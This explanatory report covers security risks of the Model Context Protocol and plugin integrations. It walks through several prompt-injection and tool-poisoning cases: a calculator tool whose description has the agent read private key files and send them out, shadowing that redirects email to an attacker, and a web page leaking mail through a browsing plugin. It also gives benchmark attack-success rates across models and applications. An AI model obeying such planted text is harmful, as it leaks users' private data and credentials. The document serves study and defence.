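# Security risks of the Model Context Protocol and plugin integrations: reviewing tool descriptions and monitoring changes after installation

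## How AI agents are connected to outside tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, such as files, databases and online services. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it has become the usual way to connect an AI agent to software that the agent's maker did not write. An *integration* is any third-party component that gives an agent new tools. Most integrations are now MCP servers, though some products call theirs plugins or connectors. An integration also adds third-party text to the model's input. Both the tools and the text can change after a user has approved them, and most of the security problems with integrations stem from this.

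### Why a model needs tools

A language model takes in text and produces text. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's launch post for an early integration system, explained two resulting limitations. The model has only the information in its training data, which may be out of date and contains nothing about a particular user's affairs. And although it can write good instructions for booking a table, another process has to carry them out.

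An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model's output names an action, the program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again until the task is finished. A tool is one action that the program lets the model request, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. The model only writes the request, and ordinary software carries it out, so a check can be added between the request and the action.

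A single question can set off several tool calls. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting. ChatGPT may then check a calendar, find recent Slack messages and emails, and read documents in Google Drive.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The *host* is the application the user runs, such as a chat app, code editor or agent. It contains the model or a connection to one, and it holds the conversation. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to the host. The *client* is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) observe in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* that people often call the whole application a client.

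The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the part of the specification that defines these roles, states that the full conversation stays with the host and that servers should not be able to read it or look into one another. A weather server, for example, receives the name of a city but not the chat that led to the question. But this separation doesn't extend to the model's input, where the host combines text from all its servers. Whatever the model then writes into a tool's arguments goes to that tool's server.

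### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chat app connected to a weather server whether to take an umbrella in New York. The app's client and the server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a simple format in which each request names a method and its parameters. *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes the exchange as follows.

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool it offers.
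2. The host places those definitions in the model's input, together with the user's question.
3. The model selects a tool and writes out the arguments: here `get_weather`, with New York as the location.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with that name and those arguments. If the host asks the user for approval, it does so before this message leaves.
5. The server runs its own code and returns a result, in this case a few lines giving the temperature and the cloud cover. Results can also contain images, audio, links or structured data.
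6. The host adds the result to the model's input. The model answers the user or requests another tool.

A server can also interrupt step 5 to request missing information, such as a user name. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

Hosts handle step 2 differently. A long list of definitions takes up room in the model's input, so Claude has a feature called Tool Search that loads a description only when the model needs it. According to Anthropic, this saves more than 85 percent of the input space in setups with many servers (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*). Step 2 still happens for any tool the model needs, but later.

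MCP differs most from ordinary software in step 3. A programmer who uses a code library decides which of its functions run and when. With MCP, the model chooses which tools to call and when, based on the conversation and the tool definitions, which is why the Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled". The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, but a host can ignore these recommendations and still conform.

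Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 MCP applications from GitHub and found that only 37.2% require a person's approval before a tool runs. Other controls were more common, with 90.8% logging at least some activity and 77.2% letting the user switch servers or tools on and off. Logs can help an investigator afterwards, but they don't prevent a tool from running. A language model did most of the labelling. The sample consists of public projects with at least ten stars, so the figures represent open-source hosts better than the few commercial products that most people use.

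### What a tool definition contains

Here is a short definition for the weather tool, adapted from the specification's own sample:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Return today's weather for one place.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A town, or its postal code"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
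  }
}
```

- **`name`** is the identifier that the model writes when it requests the tool. It should be unique within one server. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, and the host then has to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix.
- **`description`** is the *tool description*, the natural-language account of what the tool does. The specification labels it human-readable, but the model is its most important reader and relies on it to decide when and how to use the tool.
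- **`inputSchema`** is the machine-readable list of arguments and the values each may take. This tool accepts one argument, `location`, which must be a string and which the model must supply. The argument has a description of its own, and the model reads that as well.

A tool definition may also include a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

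The definition does not include the tool's code. A host can check that arguments fit the schema, but the schema does not show what the server will do with them. For example, the server could record every place its users asked about, and the definition above would be the same.

### Local servers, remote servers and registries

A local server is a process on the user's own machine. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, written on launch day, Willison (2024) described how the Claude Desktop app started each of the first servers and exchanged messages with it over standard input and output, the plain text channels that an operating system gives every program. Installing a local server therefore means running someone else's program. The protocol's guidance for developers, *Security Best Practices*, warns that such a program may have direct access to the user's system.

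A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client connects to it over HTTP, the protocol of the web. When the server handles private data, the client usually presents an OAuth token. OAuth is a common standard for delegated access. The user signs in with the service and approves certain permissions, and the service issues a token that grants them, so the client never handles the password. Under the same guidance, a server must refuse any token that was not issued specifically for it, because otherwise a token meant for one service could be used to access another.

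Someone who installs a local server from an open-source package can read the code and keep a copy of that exact version. With a remote server, an outsider sees only the tool definitions and the responses, and the operator can replace the code without users downloading anything.

Users and hosts find servers through a *registry*, a public catalogue. According to the Model Context Protocol project's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry stores entries that point to servers, not the servers' code. Each entry points either to a package on a site such as npm or PyPI, where programmers publish software, or to the address of a remote server. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or internet domain in a server's name. This check confirms who published a server, but not whether it is safe. The project leaves security scanning to the package sites and the marketplaces that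 use its data. The registry is still in preview.

### From ChatGPT plugins to the 2026 revision

The practice of putting tool descriptions in a model's prompt is older than MCP. OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023 with twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, and ChatGPT placed documentation for each enabled plugin in the model's prompt. Each plugin's developer wrote a manifest, a short file with one description for the user and another for the model, so the two could receive different accounts of the same plugin. Developers knew of the main risk from the start, because OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received.

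Plugins worked only in ChatGPT, although OpenAI expected open standards to follow. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced an open standard on 25 November 2024, arguing that building a custom connection for every data source does not scale. Connecting ten applications to twenty services could need two hundred separate connectors, whereas with a shared protocol each of the thirty implements it once. The first release supported local servers in Claude Desktop, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and others. OpenAI decided to adopt the standard in March 2025 and Google in April, according to TechCrunch headlines in the references of Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*.

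The protocol's March 2025 revision added remote servers and authorization, and a preview of the registry followed in September. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so no single AI company owns it.

The revision of 28 July 2026 changed how clients and servers communicate. Until then, a connection opened with a handshake, an exchange of `initialize` messages that settled which protocol version and features the two sides would use. A remote server could then issue a session identifier for later requests to carry. The revision removed both the handshake and the session identifier, according to the Model Context Protocol's change list, *Key Changes*. Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities. The project made the change because operators of busy servers had needed to send each user's requests back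 to the same machine or share session data among machines. Now any machine can answer any request, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

Some servers still need to keep information between calls. A shopping server, for example, can return an identifier for a new basket, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in the next call. The revision also requires the tool list to be the same across connections, although the list may depend on a request's permissions and may change over time. A caching period and optional notifications help clients keep their copies current.

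Servers can now supply text other than tool definitions. On 24 November, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which servers also publish *skills*, written guidance on workflows and good practice. Claude loads a skill when it needs one. Skills update with the server, and users don't install them separately.

### How widely people use it

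The project's main measure is downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million a month a year earlier. The total has passed 5 billion, including more than 4.5 billion in the past year. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so these figures are a better measure of development activity than of the number of users.

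Figures for actual use are less complete. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in Claude's connectors directory and millions of daily users. Faisal reports more than 10,000 connectors available for Claude in November. The gap seems more likely to reflect a difference in what Anthropic counted than a tenfold rise in four months. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August. The January number is not given, and OpenAI was expanding its support for MCP during that period, but growth on that scale is hard to attribute to developers' experiments.

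### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Prompt injection* is text from an outside source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It is possible because the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results all reach the model as text, and models do not reliably distinguish text they should follow from text they should only read. The malicious text may be in a web page, an email or a tool result. When it is in a tool definition, researchers call it tool poisoning.

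A *confused deputy* is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for them when they lack that authority themselves. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write in a system directory. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to keep them apart.

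The Model Context Protocol security guidance uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a flaw in servers that pass requests on to another company's service, which lets an attacker exploit consent the user gave earlier. Hardy's broader sense fits agents well. An agent uses its user's files and tokens while reading text from strangers, so it can accept an entire plan from the wrong person, rather than just a file name as Hardy's compiler did.

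## What authority a connected server gains

When a user connects a server, the consent screen may list a few permissions, such as reading a calendar, but the server's authority is wider than that. Its own code can act with whatever permissions and credentials it holds, the text it supplies can lead the agent to use tools from other servers, and the agent can send it private data in the arguments of a tool call. Logins and tokens mainly limit the server's own code, so a server without a token can still do harm through the agent.

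### What the server's own code can do

A local server normally runs with the operating-system permissions of the user who started the host, so it can read that user's documents and saved keys, change files and open network connections. Its tool definitions do not limit this access. A server with a single currency-conversion tool can read the same files as one that lists file-access tools. The Model Context Protocol security guidance therefore requires hosts with one-click installation to show the user the exact command before running it. It also recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach.

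Many local servers also need a key for an online service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that a server communicating over standard input and output take its credentials from its environment (the settings it receives at start-up) instead of using the protocol's OAuth procedure. Such a key has whatever permissions its owner gave it and often stays valid until someone revokes it.

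A remote server has no such access to the user's disk. Its token gives it authority over the user's accounts, within the limits set by the token's scopes (named permissions such as `files:read`). In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security research, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) pass on a warning that people misjudge what local programs and remote services can each access because they use the same term for both.

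Users can also give a remote service far more than a token. In June 2023, *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 ChatGPT plugins by reading their manifests and interface specifications and trying out the ones that looked risky. Plugins ran on their developers' machines, and two asked for a way to log in to the user's own servers. One asked the user to add its key to the list a server accepts, and the other asked for a password or private key. Both plugins managed servers remotely, so they had a use for this access. But the developer, or anyone who broke into the developer's systems, could have taken over the user's server completely.

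### What the agent can be led to do with its other tools

MCP servers cannot call one another, but the model reads text from all of them. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) gives the example of a weather server and a banking server connected to the same assistant. The weather server cannot query the bank, but its text can instruct the assistant to do so. The weather server needs no bank credentials of its own because the assistant already has access.

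The text a server returns may come from someone other than its operator. An agent connected to a customer-support server, for example, may read messages from anyone who can open a ticket, so an attacker can send text to the agent even if the server itself isn't malicious.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) measured how this risk changes with the number of servers. In each test, an attacker controlled one server. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when that was the only server, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. In the five-server tests, 72.4% of attacks also compromised the operation of other servers. The steady rise is more useful than the exact rates, which depend on the attacks and models tested.

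The same experiments tested a simple defence, a system prompt instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation. It reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%. The study's own extension to the protocol reduced it to 8.7%, which suggests that software outside the model has to keep the servers separate. In current MCP applications, that software is the host. Gaire and colleagues describe human approval in the host as the main defence, and often the only one, but most of the open-source hosts that Majeed and colleagues examined do not require it.

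### What data the agent may pass to the server

The server's author chooses which arguments a tool asks for. A weather tool could ask only for a town, but one that asks for the user's full question may also receive the reason for a trip and the names of the people going. Access tokens do not limit this, and even a free service without a login can receive whatever the model puts in the call.

ChatGPT plugins already had this problem. Iqbal and colleagues found 35 that could potentially harvest user data, for instance by requiring an unnecessary account or defining overly broad inputs. One plugin received users' conversations to convert them into PDF files, and in the researchers' test the text included login credentials. According to its privacy policy, the plugin did not collect personal information, but its specification contained nothing to remove such information before the text left ChatGPT.

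These counts show what plugins were able to do, and the researchers did not attribute malice to the developers. A PDF exporter, for example, needs the text it exports. OpenAI replied to the study that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users, other plugins and the platform at risk. This seems right, because a conversation can leak even when the platform is working as designed.

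### How acceptable tools combine into a leak

Suppose an agent has a mail reader, a web reader and a message sender. A reviewer could reasonably approve each of them. The user then asks the agent to summarize a web page where an attacker has placed instructions for AI assistants to forward the user's recent mail to the attacker's address. If the model follows those instructions, it calls the mail reader and then the message sender. The attacker receives the mail even though every server works as intended and every call uses a valid permission.

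This kind of leak requires a way to get the attacker's text in, access to private data, and a way to send that data out. The three tools provide these as follows.

| Tool | Brings in outsiders' text | Reads private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Yes, anyone can send mail | Yes | No |
| Web reader | Yes | No | Yes, inside the address it requests |
| Message sender | No | No | Yes |

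A tool that reads web pages can also send data out, because requesting a page sends its address to the site's owner, and an address can contain data. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, an article on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration of this from May 2023. A web page took control of ChatGPT through a browsing plugin, a second plugin fetched the user's email, and the browsing plugin then sent out a summary of it in a web request, so the attack needed no tool for sending messages. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of a plugin attack that extracted private data.

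*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) applies the "lethal trifecta", Willison's later name for the combination, to business software. A product manager's agent may connect to an issue tracker, customer support, email and a data warehouse. An attacker who can write to any of these systems can try to get data out of the others.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers. They found that 1,062 tools (8.7%), spread over 370 servers (27.2%), could perform at least one step of the attack. They assume that the host, the model and every server are uncompromised, and that the attacker can only plant text where a tool will read it. Checking each server for malicious code would therefore not prevent the attack.

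If *r* tools read private data and *s* tools send data out, data from any reader can leave through any sender, so there are *r* × *s* possible leak paths. An agent with 10 readers and 6 senders has 60, and a seventh sender adds 10 more, even if it is the safest of the seven. A tool that does both counts as both a reader and a sender. The three-tool example has one reader and two senders, so it has two paths, and removing the message sender still leaves one.

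This is a count of opportunities, not a probability. Some paths will be impractical, and each needs a way for the attacker's text to arrive. With *i* tools that bring in such text, *r* readers and *s* senders, there are *i* × *r* × *s* complete chains. *Trivial Trojans* overstates the growth in two-tool paths when it describes the attack surface as growing exponentially with each server. If *n* tools are divided evenly between readers and senders, there are *n*²/4 paths. The work of reviewing tools one by one grows only in proportion to *n*, so a reviewer who never considers pairs will leave more and more paths unchecked as tools are added.

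Removing one sender from the larger agent eliminates ten of its sixty paths, and removing every sender eliminates all of them. Dividing its tools between two agents, each with 5 readers and 3 senders, leaves 15 paths in each and 30 in total, if the agents cannot pass data to each other. A reviewer therefore needs to know which tools an agent already has before approving another.

### Confused deputies, token passthrough and broad scopes

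The agent in the mail example is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The protocol's security guidance describes a narrower case, in which a proxy server connects many clients to one outside service but always uses the same client ID with that service.

1. A user approves the proxy's access, and the service stores a cookie in the browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link that starts another login.
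3. The service recognizes the client ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then act as the user.

The user approved the proxy but not the attacker's client. To prevent this, the proxy must record which clients each user has approved and show its own consent page before it forwards anyone to the service.

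Token passthrough is a simpler mistake, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it there unchanged. The other service may then skip checks it assumes the server has made, and may log the request under the wrong party. Someone with a stolen token can also use the server as a relay. The specification forbids passthrough, so a server that calls another service has to obtain a separate token for that service.

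Over-broad scopes are harder to forbid, because a general-purpose client doesn't know in advance what a server will need. The authorization rules recommend that the server name the necessary scopes when it first refuses a request. If it doesn't, the client should ask for every scope the server lists. The user can then decide on the consent screen, although according to the security guidance, people abandon consent screens with too many entries. When a later operation needs more, the client requests a new token that combines the old scopes with the new ones. This preserves permissions that other tasks depend on, but a token therefore tends to gain authority with use.

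Even a carefully designed client cannot request a narrower scope than the service offers. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of the GitHub server granted it read and write access to both public and private repositories, which made a data leak between them possible. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* (2023) reported a similar problem with ChatGPT plugins. It found that 51 of 445 approved plugins used OAuth and so probably acted on users' behalf on other services. Through one of them, a malicious web page could make a user's private GitHub repositories public. OpenAI's store listed this plugin even though the store's rules required plugins to ask for confirmation before acting.

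### What the authorization rules fix and leave open

MCP had no authorization framework at launch. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the additions since then. The March 2025 revision introduced rules based on OAuth. The June 2025 revision required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, so that a malicious server could not obtain a token meant for another service.

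When a client uses many login services, an attacker who runs one of them may trick the client into sending the attacker a code issued by another. To address this, the July 2026 revision requires clients to compare the issuer named in a login response, if one is named, with the issuer they expected. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the revision also reinforces the rule that clients may use their credentials only with the login service that issued them.

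These rules apply only where someone implements them, and authorization remains optional. The OAuth procedure covers only connections over HTTP, which leaves out most local servers. Servers from the protocol's first year may still follow older practices. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites an April scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet, though that figure doesn't measure how many lack a login.

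Kale also warns about the identifiers that servers now use to keep information between calls, such as a shopping basket number. These pass through the conversation, where injected text could reveal or replace them. Kale treats a stolen identifier as a valid credential, but it works as one only on servers that ignore the Model Context Protocol security guidance, which forbids accepting an identifier as proof of identity and recommends tying it to the logged-in user.

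The NSA slightly overstates the problem when it criticizes the protocol for leaving the expiry, renewal and revocation of tokens to implementers. The protocol's November 2025 rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already recommended short-lived access tokens. For clients that cannot keep a secret, they also required login services to replace refresh tokens, the credentials that clients exchange for new access tokens, with new ones. The agency's other complaint is more accurate. A host and a server have no standard way to exchange role-based permissions when they connect, for example to agree that an agent may read records but not delete them.

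None of this would stop the leak in the three-tool example. OAuth can establish that the user gave the agent access to the mailbox and that the token is genuine, but not whether a particular call came from the user's request or from a sentence on a web page. Zhao and colleagues trace their attack to the lack of any separation between outside text and tool calls, and to the lack of fine-grained limits on what a tool may do once a task has begun; better tokens help only with the second problem.

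### The growing share of tools that act

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on its tools, which have become more powerful. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected public MCP servers from GitHub and Smithery, a large registry, up to February 2026. Stein then removed duplicates, unstarred projects and anything that was not a server with clearly defined tools, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

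A language model then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file or an account. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% on servers from registered companies. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, so much of the increase comes from the popularity of particular servers, especially those that control a browser or a whole computer. A browser-control tool fits every column of the table above if the browser is logged in to the user's accounts, because it can read a page written by a stranger, open private mail and submit a form.

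Stein measured usage by downloads and could match only 3,854 servers to download figures. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server, even tools that no agent ever calls, so servers with many tools get extra weight. The figures omit remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chat apps, and they overrepresent software developers. The early shares rest on little data, since downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

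Action tools also don't correspond exactly to the senders in the *r* × *s* count. A tool that edits a local file is an action tool but may have no way to send data out, while a web reader is a perception tool that can send data out. The study is therefore better evidence of how much an agent can change than of how many ways it can leak data. Payment tools are the clearest example of harm without a leak, because injected text can cause a loss in a single call without any private data being read first. The number of public servers able to make payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

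## How tool descriptions steer an agent

A tool description reaches the model whenever the host loads the tool, whereas an agent encounters a malicious web page only if a task leads it there. The model also needs to act on the description, so an attacker who writes one can influence tasks unrelated to the attacker's tool. Some recent models resist this far better than the models of 2025 did, but resistance varies greatly between models. In tests from July 2026, poisoned tool definitions led to an action the attacker wanted in 0.4% of runs with the most resistant model and 49.7% with the least resistant.

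### Why a model cannot ignore a description

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and so needs checking. Programmers usually protect software from outsiders' text by making sure no program runs it. For example, a database command in a customer review is harmless as long as the web shop only stores and displays it.

A host cannot stop tool descriptions from affecting the model's behaviour without making them useless, because the model uses them to choose between tools.

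Honest descriptions also contain guidance for the model. The Model Context Protocol specification advises servers that store information between calls, such as a shopping basket, to state in a tool description how long they keep it, so that the model can take this into account. Some descriptions also direct the model to other tools. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, collected 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers, and at least six named another tool on the same server, for example as a better choice for some task. A host that rejected every description containing an instruction or mentioning another tool would therefore reject honest ones.

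So the model has to accept a stranger's guidance on how to use one tool but disregard their guidance on anything else. The two kinds of guidance can be worded the same way. For example, "This tool needs the name of a town" and "this tool needs the contents of your key file" both state what a tool requires.

### From the server to a changed action

A poisoned tool description can steer an agent even if the agent never calls that tool. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tool poisoning, bases its tests on this kind of attack.

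1. An attacker publishes a server and adds an instruction to the description of one of its tools.
2. A user connects the server, and its definitions enter the model's input, typically in the system prompt, where the application's developer also puts instructions.
3. The user asks for something ordinary, such as creating a file.
4. The model chooses its next step on the basis of all the text in its input. If it follows the attacker's instruction, it first calls a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose, for instance to read a private key.
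5. The host receives a valid call to a tool that the user has approved, and carries it out.

In this sequence, the attacker's server only supplies its list of tools, so a log of tool calls to that server would be empty. To get the key out, the attacker still needs a tool that sends data, but the agent may well have one from another server.

*Jumping the line* (2025), an article by the security company Trail of Bits, explains why this undermines the protocol's main safeguard. MCP relies on the user's consent before a tool runs, which assumes that a tool can do harm only when the agent calls it. Here the user could refuse every call to the attacker's tool and still lose the key. The user could also refuse the call to the legitimate tool, but would first have to notice that something is wrong with it, and approval screens often make that difficult.

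### The calculator demonstration

Invariant Labs, another security company, demonstrated tool poisoning in April 2025 with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's code was harmless, but its description instructed the agent to read two private files and put their contents in a free-text note that the tool accepted along with the numbers. One file held the settings for the user's MCP servers, which can include access keys, and the other held a key for logging in to other computers.

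The researchers connected the tool to Cursor, an AI code editor, and asked for a simple sum. The model read the files, passed their contents to the tool and explained addition to the user. Cursor's interface showed the tool but not its description. Claude Desktop was also vulnerable, according to Shaikh and Montaruli.

The agent read both files with its own permissions and passed their contents to the calculator as an ordinary argument. The calculator's code never opened either file, so someone who reviewed only that code would have found a function that adds two numbers and accepts a note, which is odd but not obviously dangerous.

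In a second experiment, the calculator's description contained a rule about an email tool from another server. Without needing to call the calculator, the agent then addressed all mail to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

### Poisoning, shadowing and promotional wording

The first experiment is *direct poisoning*, in which a tool description explicitly instructs the agent to do something harmful. The second is *shadowing*, in which a definition from one server changes how the agent uses a tool from another. Shadowing can be harder for a user to notice, because the agent calls the tool the user expected and only one value in the call is wrong.

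A cruder method is to give a malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one, so that the host confuses them. Pydantic AI, a library for building agents, refuses to load two tools with the same name. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, this rule blocked the 14 attacks that reused a name, although it doesn't inspect descriptions.

A tool description can steer an agent without containing a harmful instruction. It may present its tool as the official, best or most urgent choice, so that the model chooses it over a competitor's. This can matter even if the tool works well, because the chosen tool receives the arguments, which may be private, and its operator may charge for each call. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, recommends filtering out metadata that could bias the choice of tool. In practice, it would be hard to decide what to filter, because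 almost every description promotes its tool to some extent.

Extreme attempts to steer an agent are easier to recognize. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a logging tool whose description claimed priority over the tools of every other server. In Cursor, the agent ran the logging tool before other tools, and the logging tool recorded which tools the agent used and what the user had asked for. Four of the seven applications tested blocked this attack completely.

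Instructions can also appear in the input schema, and Shen and colleagues count its descriptions of individual arguments as part of the same attack surface. The calculator's note relied on the schema, which supplied the argument through which the data left. A reviewer who reads only the main description will miss any instructions in the schema.

### What the specification requires

The current Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations, which are metadata such as a label marking a tool as read-only, as "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". In a post about annotations, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) called this rule a compromise. The designers decided to treat every annotation as a hint, distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

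This rule doesn't mention the description field. In the overview of the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) applied the same caution more broadly, to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations". That phrase can reasonably include the description field, although the overview used "should" rather than "must".

A host can also distrust an annotation more easily than a description. If a server labels a tool as read-only, the host can ignore the label and ask for approval anyway, but it can't ignore the description without making the tool nearly useless. Shaikh and Montaruli found no mandatory rules in the specification for how a host should handle descriptions. The specification does require format checks on some definitions. For instance, a client that connects over HTTP must drop a tool if its schema contains a malformed instruction for copying an argument into a web request's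 headers.

Makers of agent software mostly treat the problem as someone else's responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all five. LangChain, whose library had the most downloads of those tested, replied that its software should pass on MCP information exactly as it arrives. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen library describes MCP servers as trusted. That makes sense for a company that runs or vets all its servers, but under the specification, annotations are untrusted by default. The maintainers of MCP's own development kit responded to a report about tool definitions that change after approval by pointing to the host's review of tool calls.

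### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models comply with poisoned tool definitions. They wrote the definitions with the help of language models, added them to 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and gave each agent an ordinary request. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote a call that used a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose. The paper gives two totals for its test cases, 1,348 and 1,497.

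The benchmark tested 16 models, four of them both with and without a reasoning mode, and counted these as 20 agents. Attacks using poisoned tools succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, ranging from 5.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The benchmark did not measure how common such tools are.

Attacks meant to change an argument, such as an email's recipient, in a tool call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks meant to make the agent call a different tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's apparent purpose, and 26.7% when it didn't.

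When an attack failed, the model had usually just carried on with the user's task. Few attacks failed because the model recognized them, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest refusal rate, refused less than 3% of the time. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the benchmark didn't count as a success because the attack was meant to work without such a call. The attacker's text still changed what the agent did in those cases, so the success rates understate its influence.

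The researchers also took attacks that others had designed for tool results and put them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b, these succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, while the benchmark's own attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time when the model used reasoning and 14.0% when it didn't. They attribute this to a tool result being the newest text in the model's input, while a description is part of the background, so an instruction in a description has little effect unless it relates to something the user later asks for. If they are right, how well a model resists malicious tool results such as web pages is a poor guide to how well it resists malicious descriptions.

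Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their reasoning results support this, since turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3. The evidence on model size is weaker, because the rate did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

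### Automatically written attacks

An attacker can revise a description until it works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *MCP-ITP*, using one language model to rewrite poisoned descriptions and others to judge the results. They studied *implicit tool poisoning*, in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool, and compared their descriptions with the hand-written ones from 548 MCPTox cases.

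With the rewritten descriptions, the success rate rose by more than 10 percentage points in eight of 12 model settings. DeepSeek-V3 went from 44.8% to 78.4% and o1-mini from 59.5% to 82.9%, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Qwen3-8b without reasoning still reached only 7.4%. The rewritten descriptions also evaded automated scanners more often.

The highest rate, 84.2%, needs some caution. It is for GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. Li and colleagues report that the hand-written attacks succeeded against it 48.2% of the time, but Wang and colleagues had measured between 1.2% and 6.8% for what appears to be the same set of cases. The two papers agree much more closely on the other models they share, so the gains for DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini are better evidence, although they too come from a single run per setting. These gains suggest that tests with fixed, hand-written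 attacks can underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### Seven applications compared

The studies by Wang and Li tested models without the applications people use them in. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested seven applications with four poisoned tools. One was a version of the calculator, another was the logging tool, a third produced a link with a hidden destination, and the last contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script.

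| Application | Reading private files | Logging tool use | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |
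| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

The calculator attack still worked in Cursor seven months after Invariant Labs published it. In the 28 tests across all seven applications, 16 attacks were blocked, seven partially succeeded and five fully succeeded.

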